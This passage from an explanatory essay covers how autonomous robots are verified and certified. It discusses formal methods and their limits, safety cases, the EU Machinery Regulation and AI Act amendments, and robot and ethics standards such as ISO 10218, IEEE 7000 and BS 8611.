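
Engineers could add wet floors to the model, but then the robot would have to detect them, and a heavy load or worn tyres could also make it take longer to stop. They could instead have a monitor compare every stop with the model's prediction. This would catch many causes, including ones nobody listed, but only after the robot had taken too long to stop. The debris-grasping team similarly discovered its gripper's weakness by running the real hardware.

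For social and ethical rules, even the terms must be linked to things the robot can detect or do. Calinescu and colleagues describe this as a problem of traceability between norms and a robot's low-level actions. A proof about ALMI's rule for falls treats "HumanOnFloor" as an event that either happens or doesn't, but on the robot it is the output of software that interprets camera images and might mistake someone doing yoga for someone who has fallen. The rule also doesn't cover a person who has collapsed in a chair.

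Time causes a similar difficulty. Calinescu and colleagues note that consent may need renewing only after days or weeks, while a robot reads its sensors many times a second. If someone agreed to a camera last month, the robot's "userConsents" measure may still be true after the person has changed their mind. Asking every hour would be too intrusive, so someone has to choose an interval, and the proof will hold whichever one they choose. Calinescu and colleagues suggest using digital twins, detailed simulations of a robot and its surroundings, but say that researchers still need to link them formally to the rules. A digital twin is also a model, so people would have to check it against the real robot too.

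### Situations nobody thought of

Alan Turing remarked in 1950 that no set of rules can cover every conceivable circumstance. His example was a traffic light that shows red and green at once. He thought that stopping was probably safest but might cause some further difficulty later.

This was an observation rather than a theorem, and some activities have complete rules. Van Leeuwen and Wiedermann give chess as an example of well-designed rules. The rules for a factory robot in a fenced cell can come closer to being complete than those for a care robot in someone's home, which is one reason to restrict where a robot may work.

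Calinescu and colleagues cite Turing's remark to explain why it is hard to know when a set of SLEEC rules is "sufficient", and call for formal criteria for when to stop adding rules. For example, a program could check whether the rules give a response for every combination of measures. Twenty yes-or-no measures have about a million combinations, which a computer can list quickly.

ALMI's original rule for falls would pass that test because it gave a definite instruction whether or not the person assented, but it failed anyone who was unconscious. A program that lists every combination of the measures it has can't identify missing measures.

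A catch-all rule, such as "if no other rule applies, stop and call a person", would not have helped here, although it would be a sensible addition. Another rule did apply, so nothing would have indicated to the robot that its designers had overlooked the case of a person on the floor.

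## What evidence do standards and regulators accept?

No designer can foresee every situation a robot will meet, so whoever approves it has to decide when the evidence is good enough. Fisher and colleagues define certification as an independent body's check that a system complies with regulations, and describe it as a legal rather than a scientific assessment. Panels of experts usually write the standards, which give guidance on how to show compliance.

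### A small safety case

Manufacturers can present their evidence as a safety case, which starts with a main claim that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use, breaks that claim into smaller ones, and gives evidence for each. For the hospital's meal robot, the main claim might be "the robot is acceptably safe to deliver meals on Ward 4 at up to 0.8 metres per second". The argument then covers each hazard in turn. For collisions, it could look like this:

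| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The scanner detects anyone within 2 metres in front of the robot | Trials with people standing, in wheelchairs and on the floor |
| If the scanner shows a person, the program commands a stop at the next step | Model checking, and a review of whether the program matches the model |
| After the command, the robot stops within 40 centimetres, even on a wet floor | Braking tests with a full load |
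| The remaining collisions are rare and mild enough | A record of trips, and measurements of impact force |

The model-checking result supports only the claim about the program, which would still be true if the scanner missed many of the people on the ward.

Writing the argument out also exposes gaps. On a wet floor, the robot takes 0.9 seconds to stop and travels 40 centimetres. A person walking towards it at 1.6 metres per second covers 1.44 metres in that time, so together they close 1.84 metres, and a detection range of 2 metres is just enough. But the table doesn't give the duration of a step. If a step lasts half a second, the person and the robot come another 1.2 metres closer before the robot reacts, and 2 metres is too short. Model checking can't find this gap, because the steps in the model have no duration.

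Farrell and colleagues describe a real project of this kind, ASUMI, which involved a drone for inspecting underground mines. GPS doesn't work there, so the team focused on the drone's ability to retrace its path and land safely after a failure such as a lost signal. They analysed hazards ranging from flying too close to a wall to causing an explosion, and combined this analysis with laboratory experiments and a simulated mine.

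The main weakness of a safety case is that the people who write it usually want the product approved. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The official inquiry found that the aircraft's safety case was full of errors, partly because the people preparing it had assumed the aircraft was safe anyway. A safety case therefore needs independent reviewers who try to prove it wrong.

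### What the Machinery Regulation requires

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, will apply to new factory, warehouse and hospital robots from 20 January 2027. It does not cover cars. It also excludes household appliances that come under electrical safety law, so people may disagree about whether it covers a care robot for the home.

Several requirements concern machines with "self-evolving behaviour or logic" that can operate with varying levels of autonomy:

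- The control system must not make the machine act beyond "its defined task and movement space".
- Safety software must be able to record data about its safety-related decisions, and the data must remain available for a year.
- It must be possible to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe.
- Where relevant, the machine must respond to people appropriately and tell its operators what it is going to do and why.

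A mobile robot that drives itself must also either work in an enclosed area or carry devices that detect people and obstacles.

The limit on movement is easy to express as a property, "always, the robot is inside the mapped area", but "respond appropriately" cannot be expressed this way. An enforcer could guarantee the movement property as long as the robot can locate itself accurately. The recorded data will be more useful for explaining an agent program's decisions than a neural network's.

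The regulation also requires manufacturers to minimise operators' psychological stress, which should cover a robot arm that keeps frightening its operator. But an "operator" is someone who installs, runs, cleans, repairs or moves the machine, so this requirement does not protect a patient whom the meal robot frightens in a corridor.

The manufacturer must compile a technical file with a risk assessment and the results of design calculations, tests, inspections and examinations. If an autonomous machine's safety depends on sensor data, the file must also describe, where appropriate, the system's limitations and how the manufacturer developed, tested and validated it. National authorities can demand the source code of safety software if they need it to check compliance. Formal methods are not on the list of required documents, but a model-checking report would fit among the calculations and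 examinations.

### When an outsider has to check

For most machines, manufacturers assess their own product and sign a declaration. Six categories must be assessed by a notified body, an independent organisation approved by a government for this work. Two of the six concern machine learning, one covering safety components with self-evolving behaviour and the other covering machines with such systems built in. In one common procedure, the notified body studies the technical file, examines a sample machine and carries out tests.

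This gives manufacturers another reason to keep learned software out of safety functions. If a neural network recognises people and triggers the meal robot's emergency stop, a notified body may have to examine it. If the network only chooses the route and a short conventional program stops the robot, the two machine-learning categories probably don't apply.

It is unclear which networks count as "self-evolving". The phrase suggests software that keeps changing while the machine works, which many robots' networks don't do. The testing company Intertek (2025) also includes networks that engineers freeze after training, because their behaviour evolved during training. That makes sense for safety, since a network that can't detect someone in dark clothing is dangerous whether or not it is still learning. However, Intertek sells assessments and would gain business from this reading.

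Official guidance could settle the question, but a group of editors was still working on the guide in April 2026, according to draft minutes from the Machinery Expert Group (2026), which advises the European Commission. Industry associations asked to postpone the outside checks on AI until at least 24 months after the guidance on the topic was final. The ETUC, which represents European trade unions, opposed the delay. Neither the regulation's text as of May 2026 nor the amendments adopted in July include it.

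Standards are also late. If a manufacturer follows a harmonised standard, one that the European Commission has officially recognised, authorities presume that the machine meets the requirements the standard covers. The Commission requested standards for autonomous mobile machinery by 20 January 2026, but in April it was still preparing its first list of standards under the new regulation. CECIMO's *Joint industry call on cybersecurity and Machinery Regulation* (2026) said the relevant cybersecurity standards were not expected until late 2026. Without a harmonised standard, a manufacturer has to explain in the technical file how it met each requirement. This takes more work, but it allows unusual evidence such as a proof.

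### The AI Act after the Digital Omnibus

The AI Act, the EU's general law on AI, places extra duties on "high-risk" systems, including many AI safety components. Robot manufacturers therefore faced two overlapping sets of rules. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved machinery to the part of the AI Act where most of these duties do not apply directly. It also postponed the duties:

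| Why the AI is high-risk | Example | Source of the duties | When they apply |
|---|---|---|---|
| It has a listed use | A robot that decides which emergency patients are most urgent | AI Act | 2 December 2027 |
| It is a safety component of a product such as a medical device | Collision avoidance in a surgical robot | AI Act | 2 August 2028 |
| It is a safety component of a machine | A learned person detector on a meal robot | Machinery Regulation, after amendment | By 2 August 2028 |

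The Commission has to add requirements to the Machinery Regulation that reflect the AI Act's duties on matters such as data quality, human oversight, accuracy and incident reporting. In principle, manufacturers will then need one assessment instead of two, according to EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*. Until machinery has its own AI standards, manufacturers can use those recognised under the AI Act.

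Some robots will still come under both the AI Act and machinery law. The AI Act lists emotion recognition as a high-risk use, so software that decides whether to open the curtains by judging a person's distress from their pulse might have to comply with it from December 2027. The same robot's emergency stop comes under machinery law.

The digital rights network EDRi objects in *AI Omnibus deal* that harms from AI "do not fit neatly into product safety boxes". The concern is fair because the new machinery requirements will cover health and safety, and a robot that always serves patients of one nationality last may not injure anybody. Social Europe's *Simpler AI rules must not mean weaker safety for Europe's workers* argues that the change leaves a gap in workers' protection. The gap is limited, since the Machinery Regulation's rules on self-evolving machines start in January 2027 and the AI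 Act's duties for products were originally due to start only in August 2027. It will grow if the Commission misses its deadline.

### What the robot standards ask for

ISO 10218, revised in 2025, requires manufacturers and installers of industrial robots to assess risks and provide reliable safety functions, such as emergency stops and monitoring of the distance between robot and worker. Engineers usually express this reliability as a failure rate. Performance level d, a common level for robots, means less than one dangerous failure per million hours. This rate doesn't show whether the distance that triggers a stop is long enough.

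The 2014 edition of ISO 13482 covers personal care robots that fetch and carry, physically assist people, or transport them. It requires inherently safe design first, then protective measures, then information for users. ISO has been revising the standard to cover service robots more broadly.

IEC 61508, a general standard for safety-related electronics, recommends formal methods for more critical systems but does not require them. It "highly recommends" them only at the highest of its four safety levels, which robots rarely need. DO-333, a supplement to the main standard for aircraft software, goes further. It lets developers replace some tests with formal analysis if they justify the method and its assumptions, though they must still run some tests on the actual hardware. Robot standards could adopt the same arrangement.

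The ethical standards mostly concern how people develop a robot. BS 8611, a British guide, asks developers to look for ethical hazards as they would look for physical ones. *Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems* (2021), a white paper on robots in hazardous environments, draws on the guide's 2016 edition to explain that an ethical hazard is a potential source of harm to psychological, societal or environmental well-being. For example, bias in training data can become part of a robot's decisions and be hard to remove later, so developers should look for it early. The 2023 edition is still guidance, so a robot can't pass or fail it.

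IEEE 7000 sets out a process for developers to identify the people a system affects, find out what they value, and turn those values into traceable requirements. A checked set of SLEEC rules would be useful evidence of this work. But a team can follow the process carefully and still choose a bad rule, as happened with the robot that could not call for help when a person was unconscious.

IEEE 7001 defines levels of transparency for different groups, including users, certifiers and accident investigators. This makes transparency easier to assess than most ethical qualities. However, a robot that ignores a patient may still score well if it explains why clearly, because the score does not measure whether the robot acted well.

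### A careful and competent driver

Some legal standards have no formula. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires the government to set safety principles that aim to make self-driving vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers", but it does not specify a braking force, a following distance or a crash rate.

British courts already use a similar test, under which driving is careless if it falls below what people would expect of a competent and careful driver. But a court judges a single piece of driving, knowing what happened, whereas whoever authorises a self-driving car has to judge in advance how it will drive in situations that nobody has described.

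Formal methods can support part of that judgement, for example by proving that the car's planner always keeps the chosen following distance. As with "due care", they can't cover everything a careful driver does, such as staying well back from an unsteady cyclist. Crash statistics aren't enough either, because nobody knows the crash rate of careful and competent drivers. Driving examiners could watch recordings of difficult situations and judge the car's response. They would sometimes disagree, as they probably do about human drivers, but their judgement would be closer to what the Act requires than any single number.

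### Certifying a robot in layers

Fisher and colleagues propose dividing an autonomous system into three layers, so that regulators can ask for different evidence about each:

- **Reactions** are the low-level responses that keep the machine under control, such as braking. Engineers can test these or analyse them mathematically, much as they do for an aircraft's autopilot.
- **Rules** are the written procedures the system has to follow, such as the rules of the air. People show that they know such rules by passing a licence test. A model checker can examine whether an agent program follows them.
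- **Principles** guide the system when the rules conflict or don't cover a situation, for example by putting human life above property. People have to agree on these before a tool can check whether the system follows them.

For the meal robot, stopping within 40 centimetres would be a reaction, keeping fire exits clear would be a rule, and interrupting a delivery to get help for a collapsed patient could follow from a principle. Separating these layers prevents a good braking test from counting as evidence of good judgement. However, the layers depend on one another, since a robot with perfect rules can still block a fire exit it fails to recognise. Certifiers would also need evidence about the whole robot.

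The proposal also needs standards that a tool can check. In 2020, Fisher and colleagues considered it impossible to turn written standards into such specifications, and they found that most standards covered autonomy barely or not at all. Language models have since made the translation faster, but people still have to check the results.

Farrell and colleagues concluded in 2026 that the assurance of autonomous systems "remains unresolved". They distinguish problems that researchers still can't solve from those with academic techniques that engineers don't regularly use. Part of the reason is that the research communities have been separate. Specialists in formal methods often lack detailed industrial-scale examples, and people who build robots and software agents tend not to know what formal methods can do. Regulators who ask for a track record will therefore find mostly small demonstrations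 rather than products.

### Should a regulator trust a proof?

*Principles for the Development and Assurance of Autonomous Systems* argues for formal evidence. A proof covers situations that testers never try. The paper recommends using the strongest methods on the most critical components, so a team can verify a robot's high-level decisions without verifying all of its software. It also recommends making every requirement traceable through the design to the finished robot, which helps a regulator see what each proof is for.

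The objection to accepting a proof is that the regulator has to trust a model of the robot, which few regulators can inspect. An inspector can watch a braking test and see whether the robot stops. To judge a model-checking result, the inspector has to know whether the model matches the software, whether the formula means the same as the English requirement, and whether the assumptions hold on the ward. Specialists get these things wrong too. One rule for the dressing robot was evidently meant to make it call for help in an emergency, but the rule as written required nothing in that case, and the robot passed the check.

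This is a good reason to reject a bare statement that a robot is "formally verified", but not to reject proofs. Tests also rest on assumptions, such as that the tester chose realistic situations. A manufacturer can make a proof much easier to judge by supplying:

1. the property in plain English, with examples of behaviour it allows and forbids;
2. a list of the assumptions, each with a test or measurement to support it;
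3. a deliberately faulty version of the design, to show that the checker detects the fault;
4. the files needed to run the check again.

An inspector with no training in logic could then ask why the examples don't include an emergency, or measure the robot's braking on a wet floor. A specialist would still have to compare the model with the software, and notified bodies would need to hire or train specialists.
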